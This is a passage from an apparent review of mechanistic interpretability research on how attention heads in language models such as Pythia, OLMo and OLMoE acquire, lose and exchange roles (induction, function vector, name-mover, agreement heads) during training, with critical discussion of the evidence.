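The model's two previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, also started out completing short phrases. They may have changed less than their labels suggest. Attending to the previous token already helps a head complete a three-token sequence, so these heads might have kept much of their attention pattern while heads in later layers began to use their output in a new way.

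### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues explain the later role of head 0:7 by a "multigram circuit", in which first-layer multigram heads pass information to multigram heads in the second layer. A single head can store simple sequences with gaps, as Elhage and colleagues showed, but more complex patterns may require two layers. In "(see the map (page 4) first)", for example, the model has to match the first closing bracket to the inner opening bracket and keep track of the outer pair, which is still open.

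The idea came from refined LLC curves, for which the researchers estimated each head's coefficient against the predictions of a one-layer transformer instead of real text. This measures how tightly a head's weights are tied to patterns that one layer can learn. The curves resembled those for ordinary text early in training and diverged around stage LM3 (steps 6,500 to 8,500). In that stage, the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads began to fall while those of second-layer heads rose. The second-layer coefficients did not start to fall until LM5, and they fell by less.

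The previous-token, current-token and induction heads had some of the largest relative falls, which were easy to explain because these heads had all completed simple sequences before they acquired their final roles. The fall in the first-layer multigram heads was more surprising, since ablations suggested that they mainly predicted multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues propose that these heads forgot some simple sequences as they began to support the second layer. The fall alone doesn't establish this, because errors in the first layer would also have mattered less if second-layer heads had learned the same sequences.

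Path patching provides a more direct test, because it isolates the information that travels from one component to another. The researchers used artificial sentences with parentheses and measured what the bracket head 1:5 received from the first layer:

1. They ran the model with the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads replaced by averages, and saved the output of head 1:5.
2. They ran the intact model on the same sentences, but replaced the output of head 1:5 with the saved one.

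Any increase in loss in the second run must come from head 1:5 no longer receiving information from those first-layer heads, because all their other effects on the model remain in place.

With nested parentheses, the loss began to increase at about the time the researchers expected the first-layer heads to change their role. With unnested parentheses, the procedure also raised the loss during LM4, but the effect was small by the end of training. So head 1:5 learned to match unnested parentheses largely without these heads but came to depend on them for nested ones.

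The weights changed in a compatible way. The K-composition score measures how far a later head's keys read from the directions that an earlier head writes to:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_F}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ is the later head's QK circuit, $W_{OV}$ is the earlier head's OV circuit, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the earlier head wrote to only one direction and the later head's keys read from only one, the score would be the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

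Composition scores between first- and second-layer multigram heads fell during LM2 and then rose during LM4. Each first-layer head's scores with all the second-layer multigram heads rose together. Meanwhile, the scores between multigram heads and induction heads began to fall. Composition scores show only that one head could read another's output, so they support the path patching results but can't replace them.

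The evidence for the circuit is good, because a causal test and the weights indicate the same timing. The evidence for head 0:7 is weaker, because the path patching ablated the first-layer multigram heads as a group. It shows that the group acquired a supporting function, but not how much 0:7 contributed. Repeating the test with 0:7 alone would show this. All of these results come from a single model with 3 million parameters and no MLPs.

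### The function vector score

Yin and Steinhardt looked for role changes in much larger models. Their function vector score, introduced earlier, measures how much a head's average output on correct examples of a task helps when the examples in the prompt are shuffled. For a head $a$ with average output $\bar{a}^t$ on task $t$, and a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ whose correct answer is $y$, the score is the change in that answer's probability:

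$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.05 on the shuffled prompt to 0.12 after the replacement, the score is 0.07. Yin and Steinhardt average this score over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

They compared this score with the induction score in 12 models: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. The top 2% of heads on each score had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. These groups are small, however. In a model with 1,024 heads, each group has about 20 heads, so a 15% overlap is three heads. In the smallest Pythia model, which has 48 heads, each group is a single head, so an overlap would be surprising.

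The two scores are still related. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score. Function vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

This relationship makes ordinary ablations hard to interpret, because removing the top heads of one type also removes some heads that rank highly on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations but spared any head in the top 2% of the other type. In the larger models, removing induction heads then did little more damage than removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced few-shot accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. These results establish that the two types have different effects in finished models, which must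 be true before we can say that a head changed from one type to the other.

### Induction heads that become function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt measured both scores at eight checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Their scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training.

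Many heads that ended up with high function vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, sometimes as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examined models that gain layers during training by copying existing ones, or that run the same block of layers several times. Function vector heads again emerged later than induction heads. In its 3-billion-parameter models, most of the strongest induction heads at the end of training came from early induction heads, but at least two started with low induction scores and became induction heads later.

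### Why the reverse might never appear

Timing alone could explain the one-way pattern. If training assigned both roles to heads at random, with induction appearing around step 1,000 and function vectors around step 16,000, every head that held the two roles at different times would have had induction first. The reverse would require a head to carry function vectors, lose that role, and then become an induction head at a stage when few new ones are forming. The direction of the change is therefore weak evidence that one role leads to the other.

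The number of function vector heads with an early induction phase is more informative. If 20 induction heads and 20 function vector heads were chosen at random from a model's 1,024 heads, fewer than one head on average would belong to both groups. Both types favour the middle layers, which raises the expected overlap. If both groups came from the same quarter of the model, the average would be about 1.6. So if a model had many such heads, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

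Choosing heads by their final scores can also make a role change look more common than it is. For example, a model might have 20 heads that perform induction at step 2,000. By the end of training, ten still do, four carry function vectors and six do nothing measurable. A study that traces only the four function vector heads back will find that all of them began with induction, but will miss that only a fifth of the early induction heads made this change and that more of them lost their role.

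Falling induction scores are also common. In the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model that Şahin and colleagues trained, many heads that had high prefix-matching scores early in training later scored lower. To show that the decline is related to function vectors, researchers would need to select heads at an early checkpoint and compare those that became function vector heads with those that did not.

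### Precursor or one of several jobs

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about these heads. One is that induction heads give the model a simple way to use the prompt, and some of them then develop into function vector heads and abandon induction because the new mechanism works better. This fits the decline in these heads' induction scores, the later appearance of function vectors and the position of function vector heads in deeper layers. Few-shot accuracy also starts to improve at about the time induction heads appear, and keeps improving afterwards. But some function vector heads have low induction scores throughout training, so an induction phase can't be necessary for every head.

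The other conjecture is that these heads do several things at once. Their induction scores would then fall because they divide their attention among more targets, even if they still perform induction. In the table above, they would count as heads that added a role or had both roles from the start.

Yin and Steinhardt think their ablations count against this second account, because removing function vector heads without high induction scores still does a lot of damage. If the important mechanism combined induction with something else, heads with little induction should matter less. This objection is weakened by the exclusion rule, which spares only the top 2% of induction heads, while a typical function vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile in induction score. Many of the heads they removed could therefore still have performed some induction. The conjecture also concerns the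 heads that seem to change, and has little bearing on function vector heads that never had high induction scores.

A direct test would ablate the changing heads at a late checkpoint and measure how well the model predicts repeated text. Predictions should worsen only slightly if the heads no longer perform induction, but more if they still perform it alongside other functions. The induction score can't replace this test because it measures only attention, as an unsuccessful experiment by Şahin and colleagues demonstrates. They penalised the attention pattern that the score detects, and the score fell, but the model still learned to copy by reading the same information from a neighbouring position.

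The term "function vector head" may also cover more than one role. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examined heads that respond to the demonstrated task in models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found that some support the correct answer while others suppress it. Two induction heads that both became function vector heads could therefore have changed in quite different ways.

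There may also be intermediate mechanisms. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every answer is one too high, such as "1+1=3", so the model has to work out the extra step and apply it to a new sum. The heads responsible are organised much like an induction circuit, but they carry the function "add one" instead of a token. In Llama 2 7B, none of them were among the function vector heads. Heads that the function vector score doesn't pick out can therefore combine induction and task information.

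### Suppressing induction during training

Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing the precursor account by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues found that this is hard to do directly, because the model keeps developing ways to copy as long as copying helps it predict the text. In a 160-million-parameter model, they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3. The model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the optimizer state for those heads, training got stuck and prefix-matching scores rose in every head.

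Their HAPAX method instead ignores the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict, which removes the reward for induction. As described earlier, this greatly weakened induction but left few-shot learning largely intact. Function vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model, and ablations showed that they remained important for few-shot tasks that copying can't solve. Function vector heads can therefore form without a strong induction phase.

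This is the best evidence against the strict version of the precursor account, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. Some prefix matching survived in the HAPAX model, and weak induction might be enough of a starting point. The HAPAX model may also have learned the tasks differently. Ablating the top two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, whereas the HAPAX model's accuracy fell gradually as the researchers ablated more of them.

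A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored tokens that completed a near match, such as the same word with and without a leading space. This excluded 52.5% of the training tokens. Accuracy at copying random sequences was 89% below that of the ordinary model, compared with 66% below for standard HAPAX. The stricter model still named countries' capitals about as often as the ordinary one (29.1% against 29.6%), but its average over all 34 tasks was much lower (10.9% against 20.6%). The lower average could be due to the loss of induction or the loss of so much other training signal, and the experiment can't separate the two.

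The two roles may also be linked because some heads are suited to both from the start. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer with a previous-token head at step 5,000 and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three heads that responded most were among the top five at the end of ordinary training. Random starting weights therefore favour certain heads for induction. If the same weights or the same position in the model also favoured them for function vectors, the two scores would be related even if neither role helped the other to develop.

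Comparing the ordinary and HAPAX models could check this, because they started from identical weights. If the same heads became function vector heads in both models but went through a strong induction phase in only one, induction would be an unlikely cause. Models with a built-in copying mechanism could serve the same purpose. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) added such a mechanism to models with 1.7 billion parameters, which then had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

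### Switching roles in factual recall

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed all 1,024 heads of OLMo-7B while the model learned to recall facts. They used 160 facts in sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", covering ten relations between a subject and an answer. They analysed 40 snapshots, taken about every 5,000 steps from step 5,000 to step 200,000, as well as the final model.

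The method traces the model's prediction for each token backwards and keeps only the components that contributed more than a set amount. This takes much less compute than ablating every head in every snapshot. It also avoids a known problem with ablation, where later components can compensate for a missing head. But it only measures how much a head contributes to the prediction, not what the model would lose without that head.

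They then sorted heads by how widely the model uses them. A head gets the broadest role for which it passes a threshold of 10%:

| Role | The head is in the circuit for more than 10% of | Heads at the start | Heads at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | All tokens in the sentences | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | Subject and answer tokens | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | Answer tokens for one relation | 8 | 78 |
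| Fact-answer | Answer tokens for one fact | 11 | 99 |
| Deactivated | None of these | 911 | 601 |

(The figures for entity and deactivated heads were calculated by subtraction.) The number of active heads rose from 113 (11% of the total) to 423 (41%). General heads dominated early on, and more specialized ones joined later. Heads moved especially often from deactivated to fact-answer roles, and frequently moved back. General heads were more stable, and those that changed tended to become relation-answer heads. Layers 10 to 18 changed less than the early and late layers.

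Hakimi and colleagues also estimated how likely a head was to move from one role to another between successive snapshots. Specialized heads tended to become more general, but their number still grew because heads took up specialized roles faster than others left them.

The model's 32 MLPs seemed much more stable than its attention heads, and most kept a general role. This contrast is partly a result of the method, because the threshold for MLPs was 90% instead of 10%, and the analysis would miss changes in individual neurons, of which each MLP has thousands.

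### How much of the switching is real

The categories describe how often the model uses a head, not what the head does. A head could copy information about a country to the end of the sentence throughout training, but its role would change from fact-answer to relation-answer if the model first relied on it for one capital and later for ten.

The boundaries are also easy to cross. Answers are only a few tokens long, so a head passes the threshold for a fact-answer role if it contributes to a single answer token of a single fact. Each relation has 12 to 20 facts, so contributing fully to two or three of them is enough for a relation-answer role. A general head can lose its label if its share of tokens falls from 11% to 9%. Hakimi and colleagues report that other reasonable thresholds produce the same overall trends, which supports their finding that the number of active heads rises, but doesn't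 show that an individual head near a boundary has changed in any meaningful way.

The stability of a role is the number of heads that have it in both a snapshot and the final model, divided by the number that have it in either. General heads stayed consistent with the final model throughout training. For fact-answer heads, stability was only 0.2 at the last snapshot before the final model. If the snapshot and the final model each had 99 fact-answer heads, that score would mean they shared 33.

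Hakimi and colleagues take this as a sign of frequent role changes, but the last snapshot comes from step 200,000 and the final model from step 651,581. The model processed almost 1.9 trillion tokens in between, more than two-thirds of its training. The third of heads that kept this narrow role is a low share, but well above chance, since two random groups of 99 heads would share about ten. Snapshots from later in training could show whether these heads kept switching or changed once and then settled.

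None of these results is a role change as the four tests define it. The study is better evidence that OLMo-7B uses more heads for factual recall as it trains, and that its narrowest contributions are the least stable. A manageable next step would be to ablate a few of the switching heads before and after they switch, even if ablating all 1,024 heads in every snapshot is impractical.

### Names and places

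The model learned facts about places sooner than facts about people. Accuracy on the location group, which also includes languages and sports, first reached 80% at step 25,000, or about 105 billion tokens. Accuracy on names, such as the author of a book or the director of a film, didn't reach 80% until step 70,000, or about 290 billion tokens. The correct name was usually among the model's ten most likely answers well before it ranked first, so the remaining difficulty was choosing between candidates.

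The two groups had similar numbers of heads in each role. They differed mainly in layers 10 to 18, where facts about names involved more heads and more switching between relation-answer and fact-answer roles. Hakimi and colleagues attribute this to names being more complex, since there are many more prominent people than prominent places to choose from.

Frequency is another possible cause. In the text collection the researchers searched, the subjects and answers in the location group appeared about 92,000 times each on average, and those in the name group about 2,000 times. A model that sees a fact less often will probably take longer to settle on a way to recall it, whether or not the answer is a name. The researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing well-known authors with obscure towns that appear equally often in the training text.

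## Circuits that keep their function while their heads change

A language model can keep an ability for most of its training while the attention heads that produce it change. Researchers have found this turnover in the circuits that continue repeated text, pick the right name in a sentence and match verbs to their subjects. The steps of a circuit seem to last longer than the heads that carry them out, although only one of these studies tested the steps directly. The amount of turnover varies between training runs. In four of ten runs of the same model, the most important head for verb agreement was the same early in training and at the end.

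### Four kinds of stability

Suppose heads P and Q continue repeated text at step 2,000. At step 100,000, a researcher could ask four separate questions about that circuit:

| What might be stable | Question | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Does the model do the task equally well? | It gets worse at continuing repeated text |
| Algorithm | Does it go through the same steps? | It finds the earlier token by a different route |
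| Number of heads | Do as many heads take part? | Five heads now share the work |
| Identity of heads | Are they the same heads? | Q has dropped out and R has joined |

A model can replace every head in a circuit without changing its behaviour, its algorithm or the number of heads in the circuit, so an unchanged number is weak evidence that the heads are the same.

The usual measure of identity is the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

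$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the circuit consists of heads P and Q at step 2,000 but P and R at step 100,000, the two sets share one head out of three, so their overlap is 1/3. The overlap is also 1/3 if the circuit starts as P alone and grows to P, Q and R, although no head has left. A low overlap can mean either replacement or growth, and we have to count the heads that joined and the heads that left to tell which occurred.

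Xu counted the heads in OLMoE that attend mainly to the token being processed. Their number rose from 37 to 44 over training, as 22 of the original heads dropped out and 29 new ones joined. The original and final sets shared only 15 of their 66 distinct heads, an overlap of 0.23.

### The same steps with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested whether a model keeps the same algorithm when the heads that carry it out change. They traced circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied indirect-object identification most closely. In this task, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and not "John".

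They first took the circuit apart in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model and found three steps:

1. Induction heads pick up that "John" has already occurred. In larger models, duplicate-token heads help with this.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) pass this information on, which steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Copy suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated name.

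They then used path patching to test each step at earlier checkpoints. For step 2, they measured how much the S-inhibition heads affected the answer through the name-mover heads, and divided this by the total effect of all the heads that feed the name-mover heads. If the total effect were 4 and the S-inhibition heads accounted for 2.4, the score would be 60%. They reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, so the score could stay high when one S-inhibition head replaced another, but it would fall if a different kind of head took over the step.

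After the circuit formed, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They did not shift dramatically in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, L4H6 (head 6 in layer 4, counting both from zero) became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. In a circuit for another task, completing a range of years, the main successor head was L5H9. Successor heads make the model more likely to predict the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". L5H9 lost this behaviour towards the end of training, as L11H0 gained more of it. The model maintained its performance on both tasks despite these changes.

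This is good evidence that the algorithm persisted, because the test is causal and doesn't depend on particular heads. But at a score of 50%, heads that fit none of the expected types account for half of the effect, and a second mechanism could develop among them without an obvious drop in the score. Tigges and colleagues also tested only checkpoints at which every type of head was already present, so they would have missed any earlier, simpler method that used fewer types. They expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, might give different results.

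In all four tasks, components, including MLPs, kept entering and leaving the circuits, though the circuits gradually came to resemble the final ones. Larger models tended to have more stable circuits. Some of these changes may come from the search method, which estimates the importance of each connection and keeps the smallest set that preserves 80% of the model's performance. A very small change in the model can move a component near the cut-off into or out of the circuit. The number of components also fluctuated in some cases, with no clear pattern across models or tasks.

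### Turnover among induction heads

Xu tested every head of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at eight to ten checkpoints per model to see whether the heads that perform induction change during training. Each test sequence had 256 tokens and contained a random pair A B, followed by filler and a second A. A head passed if it reached the attention ratio of 50 described earlier. At that ratio, B receives about a sixth of the head's attention if the other 255 positions share the rest equally.

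Xu compared the heads that passed at formation, the first checkpoint where any head did, with those that passed at the end. The number of heads at formation in this table follows from the overlaps and the other figures in the paper:

| Model | Heads at formation | Heads at the end | Heads in both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
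| OLMoE | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

In OLMoE, the heads that left included the two strongest, L7H15 and L6H1, whose ratios fell from 165 and 156 at formation to 3 and 1 at the end. L9H8 rose from 25 to 165. In Pythia 1B, L5H7 was nearly tied for the strongest head at formation, with a ratio of 164, but fell to around the threshold of 50. These changes are far too large to come from small fluctuations near the threshold. The overlaps also stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100.

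OLMo's overlap is 1/3 for a different reason. Its circuit grew from one head to three, and Xu reports that none dropped out. Two of the three final heads had already passed by 10 billion tokens, so starting the comparison there would raise the overlap to 2/3, provided no other head passed at that point.

OLMo probably had some turnover that this comparison misses, because it covers only the first and last sets and can't detect a head that joins and leaves in between. Three heads passed at 23 billion tokens, but the full set of final heads did not pass together until the last checkpoint, at 3,048 billion. At least one of the three earlier heads must therefore have left later.

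OLMoE's first public checkpoint comes at 20 billion tokens, whereas Pythia 1B already had five induction heads at about 6 billion. If OLMoE's circuit formed equally early, the five heads at its first checkpoint may already have replaced earlier ones.

Xu also had only one training run of each model, so what happened to a particular head could be specific to that run. The evidence for turnover is stronger, since strong early heads declined in two separately trained models.

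Induction heads can still be stable over shorter periods. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, followed a 124-million-parameter model through a switch from one collection of web text to another. Exactly the same five heads passed the test before the switch and 8,000 steps after it. But the training after the switch covered only about half a billion tokens, and the model was already well trained by then, so the result is compatible with slow turnover over hundreds of billions of tokens.

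### What became of the former induction heads

A head with a low induction ratio may still contribute to induction in another way. Xu tested this by replacing the outputs of selected heads with zeros and measuring how often the model still predicted B after the second A:

| Heads removed | Attention pattern at the end | Change in accuracy at formation (percentage points) | Change in accuracy at the end (percentage points) |
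|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B: the three that left | First token | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B: the final circuit | Induction | Not reported | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: the three that left | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: L10H2 alone | First token | Not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: L6H1 alone | Duplicate token | Not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: the late joiners | Induction | −1.7 | −4.3 |

The former induction heads that became attention sinks no longer mattered for this task, but L6H1, which became a duplicate-token head, still did. Both outcomes occurred in OLMoE, so the difference can't simply be a result of comparing two architectures.

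Xu concludes that L6H1 moved to another step of the same circuit. Results for L3H15 support this conclusion. That head was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never an induction head, and removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads from the same layer.

However, the standard induction circuit has no duplicate-token step, because the induction head does the matching itself. Duplicate-token heads would fit better in the alternative version described earlier, which works through the induction head's queries. OLMoE might use both versions, or its algorithm might have shifted during training. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by path patching from L6H1 to the later induction heads at an early and a late checkpoint.

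The evidence that heads become duplicate-token heads also depends heavily on L6H1. L7H15 ended up with the same attention pattern, but Xu removed it only as part of the group. If the effects are additive, L6H1 and L10H2 account for 3.4 of the group's 4.0 points, leaving 0.6 for L7H15.

The low accuracy of the intact models is a more general concern. At the end of training, Pythia 1B predicted B only 4.05% of the time, OLMo 1.00% and OLMoE 4.80%. These rates are far above chance for a token drawn from nearly 10,000, but they are low enough to make effects of a few percentage points hard to interpret. When Xu removed random heads from Pythia 1B for the methods paper, one set raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. With eight other sets, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%. Some heads evidently suppress the correct answer on this test, so removing them can hide or exaggerate the effect of removing others.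 The later ablations are more reliable because Xu compared each one with four to eight random sets.

The behaviour itself may not have been stable either. Removing the three early heads from Pythia 1B at formation lowered its accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, so its accuracy must have been at least 10.2% then. By the end it was 4.05%. Accuracy in OLMoE likewise fell from at least 10.3% to 4.80%. Both models therefore became worse at induction on this test while their heads changed, so these cases may not count as turnover in the strict sense, which requires the function to persist.

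The decline may be specific to isolated pairs of random tokens. Şahin and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model continued whole repeated sequences with over 90% accuracy, which suggests that a single repeated pair is unusually difficult. Xu found that removing OLMoE's final induction heads harmed predictions of repeated tokens in web text about 7.5 times as much as removing random heads. The final heads therefore matter outside the artificial test, but neither paper tracks copying in natural text across checkpoints, which would show whether the ability persisted.

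### Attention sinks mostly accumulate

A head classed as a sink in these tests may still have a function on other text. The tests used random tokens, on which a head that responds to meaning or grammar may just attend to the first token. The ablations show only that the heads that became sinks stopped supporting induction. Xu's classes also don't include function vector heads, so a head that moved from induction to that role could be classed as a sink.

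With that limitation, sinks developed very differently from induction heads. Xu found that their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia 1B, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and reported that no sink reverted. That may not hold for OLMo, because one part of the paper dates the model's first sink to 10 billion tokens, while another lists none at 52 billion. If both are correct, at least one sink disappeared for a while.

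The sinks generally formed in the middle layers first. None appeared in the first two layers at any sampled checkpoint, and in OLMoE they didn't reach the third layer until about 2,500 billion tokens into training. The middle layers also contain many of the induction heads. Xu suggests that a head can use the first token as a resting position only after earlier layers have mixed information between tokens, but did not test this.

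Xu also concludes that induction heads and attention sinks form in two separate transitions. OLMo had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens, but half of its heads did not become sinks until 264 billion tokens. OLMoE reached the same two points at 20 billion and 419 billion tokens.

These milestones are not equivalent, because three heads are about 1% of either model, while half of the heads is more than a hundred. At OLMoE's first checkpoint, 3.5% of its heads, or about nine, were already sinks. Pythia 1B had both induction heads and sinks at about 6 billion tokens. Sinks clearly kept spreading long after induction heads had formed, but it is less clear that the first sinks formed later than the first induction heads.

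### Why tracing the final heads backwards hides turnover

One way to study a circuit's history is to identify its heads in the finished model and trace them back through the checkpoints. The final OLMoE model has four induction heads. Two of them passed Xu's test at 20 billion tokens, and all four had passed by 1,677 billion, so tracing only these heads would make the circuit appear to have started with two heads and gradually gained the rest.

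This history omits the three heads that passed early and later dropped out, including the two strongest. The method traces only heads in the final circuit, so it can show when those heads acquired their role but can't find heads that lost it.

The same bias affects how one interprets Xu's finding that two-thirds of the final induction heads could be identified within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. This is a measure of recall, the share of final heads that an early test finds. Precision is the share of heads found early that are still in the circuit at the end. For Pythia 1B at about 6 billion tokens:

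$$\text{recall} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{2}{5}$$

Examining an early checkpoint is therefore a fairly good way to find heads that will matter later, but most of the heads found this way in this model will drop out of the circuit.

Following the early heads forwards has the opposite bias, because it misses heads that join the circuit late, such as L9H8. Testing every head at every checkpoint avoids both problems. But a test based on attention patterns would still miss L3H15, which supports induction without showing the induction pattern, so a complete history also requires ablations.

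### A change of heads for verb agreement

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, provide clearer evidence of turnover among heads because the ability they studied, subject–verb agreement, stayed strong. They examined Pythia 1B and ten training runs of Pythia 410M. After "The key to the cabinet", the model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The keys to the cabinet" it should prefer "are".

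The agreement gap $G$ is the average log ratio between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect verbs. The researchers used it to score each head in two ways. Necessity measures how much of the gap disappears when the head's output is replaced with its average. Sufficiency measures how far the prediction moves when the head's output instead comes from the sentence whose subject has the opposite number:

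$$\text{Nec} = \frac{G_{\text{normal}} - G_{\text{average}}}{G_{\text{normal}}}, \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{G_{\text{normal}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{normal}} - G_{\text{opposite}}}$$

In the final Pythia 1B, a single head, L13H7, carried about two-thirds of the information about number. The normal gap was 3.48. Replacing the head's output with its average reduced the gap to 1.15, so its necessity was $(3.48-1.15)/3.48$, or 67%. Swapping in its output from the opposite sentence gave a gap of −1.25, so the model preferred the wrong verb. The whole opposite sentence gives −3.48, so the head's sufficiency was $(3.48+1.25)/(3.48+3.48)$, or 68%.

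Early in training, this head had hardly mattered. The table gives the lower of the two scores for each of the three main heads:

| Step | Tokens | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 billion | 49.4% | 30.7% | Below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 10 billion | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 17 billion | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 38 billion | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 105 billion | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
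| 143,000 | 300 billion | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Over the same period, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8% and the agreement gap rose from 3.21 to 3.48, so the behaviour stayed nearly constant while its main head changed. The change was gradual, and L15H7 and L13H7 both contributed for tens of billions of tokens.

The neurons that supply these heads were more stable. Yao and colleagues used a method similar to path patching and found that many important neurons influenced the prediction first through L15H7, then through both heads, and later mainly through L13H7. At the subject position, the number of MLP neurons needed for half the effect fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000. Eighteen of those 21 were still in the final set of 31.

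The algorithm's broad steps stayed the same, but its details changed. Throughout training, neurons at the subject represented its number, a head moved that information to the end of the phrase, and the model used it to choose a verb. But L15H7 read almost entirely from the subject, whereas L13H7 also came to read from the preposition, which contributed about half as much as the subject. Layer 15 is the last layer, so L15H7 writes almost directly to the output. Information from L13H7 passes through further neurons, some of which support the correct verb while others oppose it.

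The scores don't show why L15H7 declined. L13H7 acts earlier in the network, so it may have made L15H7's contribution redundant. Removing L13H7 from the final model could show whether L15H7 can still perform the same function. Yao and colleagues hypothesize that the large early circuit serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialized one. Disabling L13H7 during training would test whether the heads in the early circuit keep their role without it.

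### How much the heads differ between training runs

In all 11 models that Yao and colleagues examined, the set of three highest-scoring heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training. This comparison can overstate the turnover, because the third head often contributes little. In Pythia 1B, the third-ranked head scored 7.2% at step 2,000 and 6.4% at the end, so a change in third place hardly affects the circuit.

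The leading head changed in Pythia 1B and in six of the ten 410-million-parameter runs. In three of those six runs, the new leading head was in an earlier layer, as in Pythia 1B. It was in a later layer in two runs and in the same layer in one. The other four runs kept their leading heads, which still scored between 51% and 88% at the end. A circuit can therefore keep its main head, and whether it does depends partly on the random seed.

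Two of the six runs also had sudden rises in their training loss, which may have caused some of the reorganisation. In one of them, none of the 12 key neurons at step 50,000 were among the 30 key neurons at the end, although performance on agreement did not drop. The other run partly lost the ability and then relearned it. Excluding both leaves four runs that changed their leading head and four that kept it.

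Nine of these ten runs come from *PolyPythias*, which reports that performance and internal representations were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. That stability evidently doesn't extend to the identity of individual heads.

A role can emerge at a similar time in different training runs even when the heads that perform it are in different positions. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured previous-token attention in nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. It typically emerged between steps 512 and 2,000 in every size, but the positions of the heads responsible varied more. Trott tracked the highest score in each model at each checkpoint. That score can change smoothly even if one head replaces another at the top, so the regular timing doesn't imply that the same head kept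 the role.

Xu compared causal effects across six runs of a 51-million-parameter model that had to recall a code word from earlier in a story. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. In another, Xu used the measurements to identify four heads in the last two layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%.

Removing the first run's four heads from the second run did just as much damage. Xu concludes that both runs use these heads, but the second run's random control removed heads only from the last two layers. Removing any four heads from its first layer might have been equally harmful. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so the two runs are also unlikely to use heads with the same numbers unless the starting weights favoured those heads in both.

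Heads from different training runs can be matched by what they attend to, which avoids relying on arbitrary labels. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of small models and five copies of a 124-million-parameter one, each from a different seed. For each head in one copy, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers differed most between runs.

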